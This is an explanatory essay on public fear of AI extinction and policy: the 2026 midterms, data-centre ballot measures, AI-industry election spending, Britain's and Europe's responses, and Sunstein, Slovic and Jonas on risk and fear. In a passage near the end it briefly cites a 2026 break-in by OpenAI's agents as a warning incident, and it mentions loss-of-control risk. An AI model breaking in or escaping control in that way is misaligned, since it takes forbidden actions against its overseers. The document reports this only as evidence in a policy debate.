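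Basu's article shows that people read the accord differently. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start". The text says it may make sense to turn the promises into law, but Congress had not done so by early December.

Trump has since moved a little on international rules. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that he discussed AI with President Xi in Shenzhen in November and said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". He gave no details, and both governments have military and commercial reasons to talk, so this is weak evidence that he now takes the risk of extinction seriously.

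### Britain's summit and Europe's law

Britain has a clearer case of a leader who responded to the fear. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said such reports would concern people and that he wanted to reassure them. About a week later he announced an international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park that November.

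Sunak was responding to fear he expected people to feel, and the experts' warning probably mattered more to him than any poll. He also wanted, for economic reasons, to make Britain the home of AI safety regulation and to attract AI companies. Shortly before the summit, he spoke of a remote risk that humanity could lose control of AI completely. In the same speech, he told people not to lose sleep over it and said Britain would not rush to regulate.

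At the Bletchley summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of possible catastrophic harm but imposed no legal duties. A more lasting result of the summit was the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, where government experts test new models with the voluntary participation of companies. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models, but its government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

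The European Union has binding rules on the most capable AI models, though fear of extinction can't have started them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, mainly to deal with uses such as hiring and policing. Lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models during negotiations that continued through the warnings of 2023. Developers of the most capable models must now assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the code of practice that accompanies the Act includes loss of control among them. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The warnings may have affected what lawmakers added, but lawmakers already had a bill to amend, while American campaigners have no comparable bill close to passing.

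### What voters said about AI in November 2026

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Pollsters asked voters about AI in several ways, and its apparent importance varied widely between questions.

| Pollster | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How much AI and data centres mattered in their vote for Congress | Crucial 23%, major 33% |
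| CBS exit poll | Whether AI data centres were a major factor | More than half said yes |
| Gallup, October | How important each of 11 issues was | AI and data centres 10th |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Which issue mattered most in their vote for Congress | AI and data centres under 1% |
| AP Voter Poll | The most important issue facing the country | Economy about 40%, state of democracy about 30% |

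The NBC figures come from Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, and the CBS result comes from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, reports where AI ranks in the Gallup and Siena polls. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war top Gallup's list in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). The AP results come from PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

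These results are compatible because a voter can call any number of issues "major" but can name only one as the most important. If respondents to the NBC and Siena polls were alike, fewer than one in 20 of those who called AI and data centres crucial would have named them as the most important issue. Cato notes that AI came last in several of NBC's state polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. In Ohio, for example, 55% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but even larger shares apparently said the same of every other issue listed.

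People also do not report their own motives reliably. A loyal Democrat who would never have voted Republican may still tell an interviewer that data centres were crucial to their vote. An issue can change a result only by changing someone's vote or persuading them to turn out, and none of these questions measured either effect.

The polls are even less informative about extinction. The NBC question combined AI with data centres, so voters who feared extinction could give the same answer as voters who feared higher electricity bills. NBC also found that majorities of voters in Ohio (58%), Texas (56%) and Mississippi (55%) thought AI would hurt society, but they may have had jobs, cheating in schools or fake videos in mind.

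### Data centres on the ballot

Voters in ten states decided directly whether to restrict data centres. According to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, Ballotpedia and CNBC counted 41 local measures. Voters favoured restriction in all of them except one in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Late on election night, another tracker listed 33 restrictive measures as passed or leading, with about a dozen still to be counted.

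Restrictions won 40 of the 41 local votes, but this is weaker evidence of national opinion than it looks, because 21 of the measures were in Ohio and campaigners tend to put questions on the ballot where they expect to win. In the NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. If opinion were near that level in each of the 41 places, restrictions would have won almost everywhere, so the local results mainly confirm what the polls had already found.

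The measures included bans, temporary halts, limits on energy use, compulsory votes before construction, and non-binding advisory votes. Even a ban applies only to construction in that place. The Free Press Journal reported that some analysts thought projects might move to other states. A company can train the same model in a data centre 200 miles away.

People's reasons for opposing data centres are mostly local. A woman from Minnesota says "we're afraid for our lives" in PBS News' *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, but the objections the broadcast lists are noise, lower property values, and energy and water use. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, reports that 65% of the 1,000 American adults they surveyed in August 2026 opposed having data centres in their communities. Asked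 to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity or water. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers. Anyone who mentioned extinction was presumably in that last group, and the respondent the researchers quote from it asked for better regulation and proof of safety.

Anger about electricity bills also predates the extinction warnings of September 2026. A year before the midterms, Democrats took two seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities, after Georgia Power raised bills six times in two years. The typical household was paying $175 a month. A voter near Atlanta told the Associated Press she wanted "more affordable pricing", according to *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025), published by Broadband Breakfast.

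Fear of AI may still have played a part. CBS found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre nearby. Evan Swarztrauber, a technology consultant on the Broadband Breakfast panel, pointed out that most Americans don't live near a data centre but dislike them anyway. He called the buildings "the physical manifestation of the technology", which gives people somewhere to object to a future they fear. But even Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, described that future to Nazzaro and Frazin in terms of lost jobs, energy prices and corrupt "Big Tech oligarchs", without mentioning extinction.

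Some politicians restricted data centres before the election. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had predicted that his state would be the centre of AI development, but in August 2026 he froze new grid connections for data centres. The freeze followed opposition to data centres, but Abbott also had a practical reason, as developers had asked for more than five times the Texas grid's record output. Public Citizen, a consumer group, then found that the state was still issuing some permits, and the state shut down the automatic system that was issuing them. Abbott still lost the election to a Democrat who said the governor had paused permits "in name only".

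### The AI industry's election spending

Supporters of the AI industry planned to make politicians afraid of them. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million, and that the two founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz together gave the same amount. The network wants a national framework for AI, which journalists at the news site NOTUS interpret as a way to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Brockman later signed the White House accord for OpenAI.

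A rival network called Public First (not the polling firm of the same name) supports stricter rules. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a related non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, and Amodei personally gave $1 million. Both sides therefore received money from the AI industry.

The biggest fight between the Leading the Future and Public First networks was over Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Bores had written New York's RAISE Act, one of the first AI safety laws to pass a state legislature. Leading the Future's network spent about $8.2 million against him, and Public First's spent about $13.2 million for him. He lost by about four points in June. The winner had the backing of the governor, the retiring congressman, and a committee supported by Michael Bloomberg that spent another $10 million, so the result doesn't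 show that voters rejected safety rules. It is also weak evidence that money defeats AI safety, since Bores's industry supporters outspent his industry opponents.

The Intercept analysed the networks' spending in late October and found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending went to competitive general election races. The Intercept suggests that the industry cut back when it saw how the public felt about data centres and AI. Leading the Future had not run out of money, since it still had $34 million.

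Public hostility to AI does not readily explain the cutback, because Public First's network, which called for tougher rules and had public opinion on its side, cut back too. By 26 October it had spent only $1.1 million on the general election, against $7.4 million for Leading the Future. Both networks may have thought that money has more effect in a primary, where few people vote and candidates belong to the same party. Still, a threat to punish any politician who regulates AI became less convincing once politicians could win votes by attacking data centres.

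### A verdict on AI, or on something else

Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. Democrats who had campaigned against data centres won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, which the party had not held for decades. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted, whose party's campaign committee had warned that data centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

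The survey researchers found some support for this view. Among Americans who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Part of that gap would exist even if data centres had changed nobody's vote, because 76% of Democrats opposed them and only 52% of Republicans did. If the sample had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, 59% of the partisans opposed to data centres would be Democrats (76/(76 + 52)). Among opponents who named one of the two parties' candidates, 66% chose the Democrat (48/(48 + 25)). The researchers still found a link after adjusting for party, ideology and demographic differences. But a voter who already liked Brown may have adopted his opinion of data centres, so the link doesn't show whether the opposition or the voting preference came first.

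Cato more cautiously concludes that AI was on many voters' minds but decided few votes, and that the economy dominated the election, as usual. Cato opposes most AI regulation, so it has a reason to play down public demand for it. However, it relies on other organisations' polls, and CBS News (2026) reached a similar conclusion, calling the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Most voters told CBS that his tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran had been the wrong decision, and people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. A president's party also usually loses seats in the midterms.

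Cato's reading fits the evidence better for Congress as a whole, but a backlash against data centres could still have decided a close race in a state with many proposed sites. Researchers could test this by comparing vote shifts in places that faced a new data centre with those in similar places that didn't. There is no evidence in the November results that fear of extinction changed any votes, and the race most closely connected to AI safety had taken place in June.

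Politicians may act on the bolder reading of the election, that voters revolted against AI, even if it is wrong. Three weeks before the vote, Levin predicted that if Brown won and Abbott lost, "everybody else in the political business" would conclude that the revolt was real. Both happened. Swarztrauber expected Republicans to move towards tougher AI bills if Democrats won by enough to take the Senate, and Democrats did take it. One such bill, the AI LEAD Act, already has a sponsor from each party and would let people sue under product liability law when an AI system harms them. Another, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents, which would make part of the White House accord compulsory.

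Levin also saw a reason for Democrats to hesitate. He expected the boom in AI investment to collapse at some point, and if that happened soon after Democrats passed a law, voters might blame the law for their losses whatever the real cause.

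## Whether policy should follow public fear

Politicians who conclude that voters are afraid of AI still have to decide whether that fear is a good guide to policy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks fear often isn't. In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), he concludes that people make many mistakes about risk, and that sensible laws "will follow statistical evidence, not ordinary people". The psychologist Paul Slovic, whose research Sunstein was reviewing, had more respect for ordinary people's judgement. The philosopher Hans Jonas worried that people might not be frightened enough.

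### When fear ignores the odds

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Sunstein argues that people with strong emotions think about how bad an outcome would be and much less about how likely it is. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid an imaginary threat.

| Threat | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
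|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A short, painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

An increase in risk from 1% to 99% is roughly two tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase raised the payment by the same proportion, people paid about four times as much to avoid losing money each time the risk rose tenfold, but only about 20% more to avoid a shock.

If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, is 80 million at a 1% risk and 800 million at a 10% risk. A government that could halve either risk should therefore be willing to spend about ten times as much on the 10% risk. If voters' fear worked like the payments to avoid a shock, they would demand only about 20% more spending on it. They might be demanding too much for the 1% risk or too little for the 10% risk.

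Sunstein also asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. A tenfold higher risk raised the average payment from $71 to $194 when the cancer was described plainly, and from $133 to $241 when the description was gruesome. The percentage increase was smaller for the gruesome description, as Sunstein had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the two increases were similar in dollars. The experiment is better evidence that people respond too little to differences between small probabilities, whether or not they are frightened, than that fear weakens their response.

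Neglecting probability can also make people complacent. In one study that Sunstein cites, researchers told people that their chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seatbelt. Over 40,000 trips, that chance adds up to about 1%. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests that vivid reminders of disaster can correct this kind of neglect. Without probability estimates from respondents, the American polls on extinction can't show whether frightened people are ignoring the odds or think extinction is fairly likely.

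### How alarm spreads

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe how public alarm can reinforce itself. After a striking event, people who know little about a danger adopt what others seem to believe. Some who privately disagree go along to avoid disapproval. As more people talk about the danger, examples come to mind more easily, which tends to make the danger seem more likely. Kuran and Sunstein call activists, companies and officials who try to start this process "availability entrepreneurs".

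Sunstein's examples include Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a buried chemical dump. The local health department publicised studies that found little evidence of harm, but these did not reassure residents. Congress then passed a law on abandoned waste sites without carefully considering how much illness it would prevent. To avoid such mistakes, Kuran and Sunstein propose protecting civil servants from sudden public demands, requiring cost-benefit analysis, and creating a public website with scientific information about risks.

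However, they also say that these campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Their examples of cascades include the struggle for black civil rights, so a belief that spreads this way can still be true.

Fear of AI fits this account only partly. The warnings of September 2026 brought a rush of supporters to a British campaign but hardly changed the share of American voters who thought AI could endanger humankind. A national cascade should have raised that share. The British surge may have been what Kuran and Sunstein call a local cascade, which affects only a small group such as activists. Expert opinion can cascade too. If a thousand researchers signed a warning because they trusted the same three colleagues, their signatures would add little evidence beyond the judgment of those three.

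### What experts may leave out

Slovic and colleagues asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. The experts' rankings followed estimates of yearly deaths quite closely. Ordinary people also considered dread, the potential to kill many people at once, danger to future generations, and whether those at risk had any choice or control. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic warned that well-intended policies may be ineffective if officials don't understand how people think about risk.

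Suppose a dangerous sport and a chemical plant each kill ten people a year, but the athletes chose the danger and the plant's neighbours did not. A regulator who only counted deaths would treat the two alike. Most people wouldn't, and they do not seem to be mistaken. Slovic found that people care about qualities of a risk such as whether it is voluntary, and superintelligence would rate badly on almost all of them.

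Sunstein accepts that it matters who bears a risk and how much they suffer. But he thinks that when people fear shark attacks or nuclear power more than experts do, it is usually because they neglect probability or don't know the facts, and much less often because they have different values. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues criticise his later proposal to give more authority to experts insulated from politics. They argue that people's views of risk partly express their values about how society should work, so handing the decision to experts can take a political choice away from the public.

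Sunstein's approach is also harder to apply to AI than to drinking water. Researchers disagree widely about the chance of extinction, and many of the best-informed researchers work for the companies a government would regulate.

Even a mistaken fear does some harm, because it is unpleasant and can lead people to take wasteful precautions. Sunstein therefore allows that if officials can't reassure people, a rule may be worth its cost partly because it calms them. But such rules reward whoever frightens the public most.

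### Giving the worse forecast more weight

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Jonas looked for an ethics suited to technologies that could destroy humanity or ruin the conditions for human life. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, explains Jonas's reasoning. The effects of modern technology reach further than anyone can predict, and the stakes are enormous, so people should give "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". Jonas took it as an axiom, without proof, that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole.

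Hans Jonas called his method a "heuristics of fear", in which people imagine a disaster to find out what they would hate to lose. Unlike panic, this fear has to be cultivated, because people don't naturally fear for strangers who will live centuries from now. Jonas thought they had a duty to cultivate it. He would not have treated a poll as a guide, since a public that felt calm might still have good reason to be afraid.

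Jonas also defended alarmists whose predictions fail, because a warning that prevents a disaster will look false afterwards. This defense is fair, but it makes alarmists hard to hold to account, since no disaster follows a baseless warning either.

Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, objects that there are risks on all sides, so nobody can take precautions against everything. A pause in AI development might delay a medicine that would save millions of lives. Jonas could reply that losing a medicine, however terrible, is not extinction. That reply is weaker if advanced AI might also prevent extinction, for instance by stopping an engineered pandemic. Each side would then have a prophecy of doom, and choosing between them would be hard without estimating probabilities.

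### Why expected loss may not settle it

Philosophers and economists disagree about whether expected loss is the right measure for extinction. Sunstein limits it to cases where people can assign probabilities. When they can't, he thinks it reasonable to follow the maximin principle and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of a pause is slower progress and the worst result of carrying on is extinction, maximin favours the pause. But maximin gives a one-in-a-trillion danger as much weight as an even chance, and it provides no way to choose if every option might end in extinction.

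The size of the loss is also disputed. Extinction would kill eight billion people and prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. If there could be 10¹⁶ such people, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save ten million future lives on average, more than a certain rescue of a million people today. Some philosophers accept that the small reduction in risk is therefore better. Others think a theory is wrong if it lets such tiny probabilities outweigh a million certain deaths, or argue that people who never exist lose nothing.

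Averages can mislead when a loss is permanent. Imagine a technology with a 51% chance of doubling the number of happy people and a 49% chance of killing everyone. Each use would increase the population by 2% on average, so someone who cared only about the average would keep using it. After ten uses, the expected population would be 22% higher than at the start, but the chance that anyone was still alive would be about one in 840.

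Someone might be almost equally alarmed by a 1% and a 10% chance of extinction without neglecting probability, because they may believe that no company has the right to take either gamble with other people's lives. Asking how worried they are can't show whether they hold this principle or failed to think about the odds. But if a government could remove only one of the two risks, it should still remove the larger one.

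### Distraction and hype

In Scientific American, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven calls vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent present harms. Katja Grace, who led the survey he was criticising, replies that the different concerns add together as reasons to be careful. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, which supports Grace with respect to individual readers.

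Politicians may still concentrate on one danger at a time. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compare a warning from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a manifesto for faster progress by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on harm to marginalised groups. They argue that all three present the future as practically fixed unless people adopt the writers' remedy, and that a government that accepts one of these stories will consider fewer options.

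President Biden's 2023 order on AI used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to decide which models needed attention. That threshold would not cover an algorithm as simple as the one that cut Tammy Dobbs's care in Arkansas.

Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they haven't shown how such stories reach policymakers. They are also a little unfair to call MIRI's position fatalistic. MIRI predicts disaster if companies build superintelligence, but it asks governments to stop them, much as a surgeon may predict that a patient will die without an operation.

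They would prefer governments to try policies on a small scale, record the harm that AI systems do, and revise the rules. One objection is that nobody can learn from extinction. They reply that most AI failures so far have been visible and limited, and that nuclear regulators learned from accidents, but they leave open whether the comparison holds. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026 gives them some support, since it was a serious warning that killed nobody. But a more capable system might not give such a warning, or governments might not act on it.

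Critics also charge that extinction talk is advertising, because a company that calls its product dangerous implies that it is powerful. Warnings could also lead to expensive rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. These motives may explain some executives' statements, but they don't explain warnings from academics or from employees who resign. Commercial interests don't always favor warnings either, since Andreessen invests in technology and dismisses the danger. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it. Legislators could reduce the influence of hype by relying on independent tests of what the systems can do.

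### Concentrated control and consent

Measures against extinction could give a few people great power. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that those who fear extinction tend to favour centralised control, and MIRI wants a global "off switch". Jonas faced a similar charge because he wrote that an ecological crisis might require a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny". Dinneen reads this passage as a warning meant to persuade people to accept moderate limits before harsher ones become unavoidable. A campaigner for AI regulation could make the same argument, though a government that gains emergency powers may be slow to give them up.

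Leaving companies alone also concentrates power. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of the cloud computing on which advanced AI depends, and proposes separating the ownership of chips, cloud services and models. Safety rules also differ in how much they concentrate power, since licensing only three companies might create a monopoly but banning the training of very large models would not. Both rules would need inspectors, and courts and legislators would have to be able to check their work.

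The argument from consent is that people should have a say in risks that others impose on them. Tran says that the public often has to live with AI without being consulted. In The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*, a former UNESCO official argues that elected officials should assess the risks, and that no other industry is allowed to judge for itself whether its products are safe to release. This last claim is too strong, because American companies can sell most dietary supplements without prior approval. But a bad supplement mainly harms those who take it, while extinction would also kill people who had never used AI.

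Consent can't require everyone to agree, or one person could stop any new technology, including one that would save someone else's life. A vote is more practical but still incomplete, because Americans can elect a Congress that regulates OpenAI, while Kenyans would face the same danger and have no vote. This doesn't show that the risk is high, but it does mean that an expert who thinks the risk is low has a reason to persuade the public, not just overrule it.

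### More control without the extinction argument

Even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible, Robodebt's victims would still have needed a way to stop the government from collecting false debts, and Uber's drivers would still want to know why they had lost their accounts. Their case for more control rests on harm that has already happened. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite research finding that few people harmed by AI receive compensation, and that those who do usually rely on older laws, such as intellectual property law. Better procedures for complaints and redress would help whether or not anyone fears extinction.

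A feeling of powerlessness is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show what to change. A veteran who doesn't know that he can ask for a review needs information more than a new right. A benefit claimant may need a new right without feeling powerless, if the software has ruled out an option she never knew about. Governments that aim only to reduce the feeling may be tempted to give people a say that rarely changes the result. It would be better to check how often people who challenge a wrong decision get it changed.

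More control for one person can mean less for another. If residents can veto a data centre, people elsewhere who wanted the jobs or the computing power have less say. The case for control is therefore strongest when a decision mainly affects the person asking for it, as with Dobbs's hours of care. It is weaker for a national policy on AI, where each citizen can reasonably ask for a vote and a hearing but not to decide the outcome alone.
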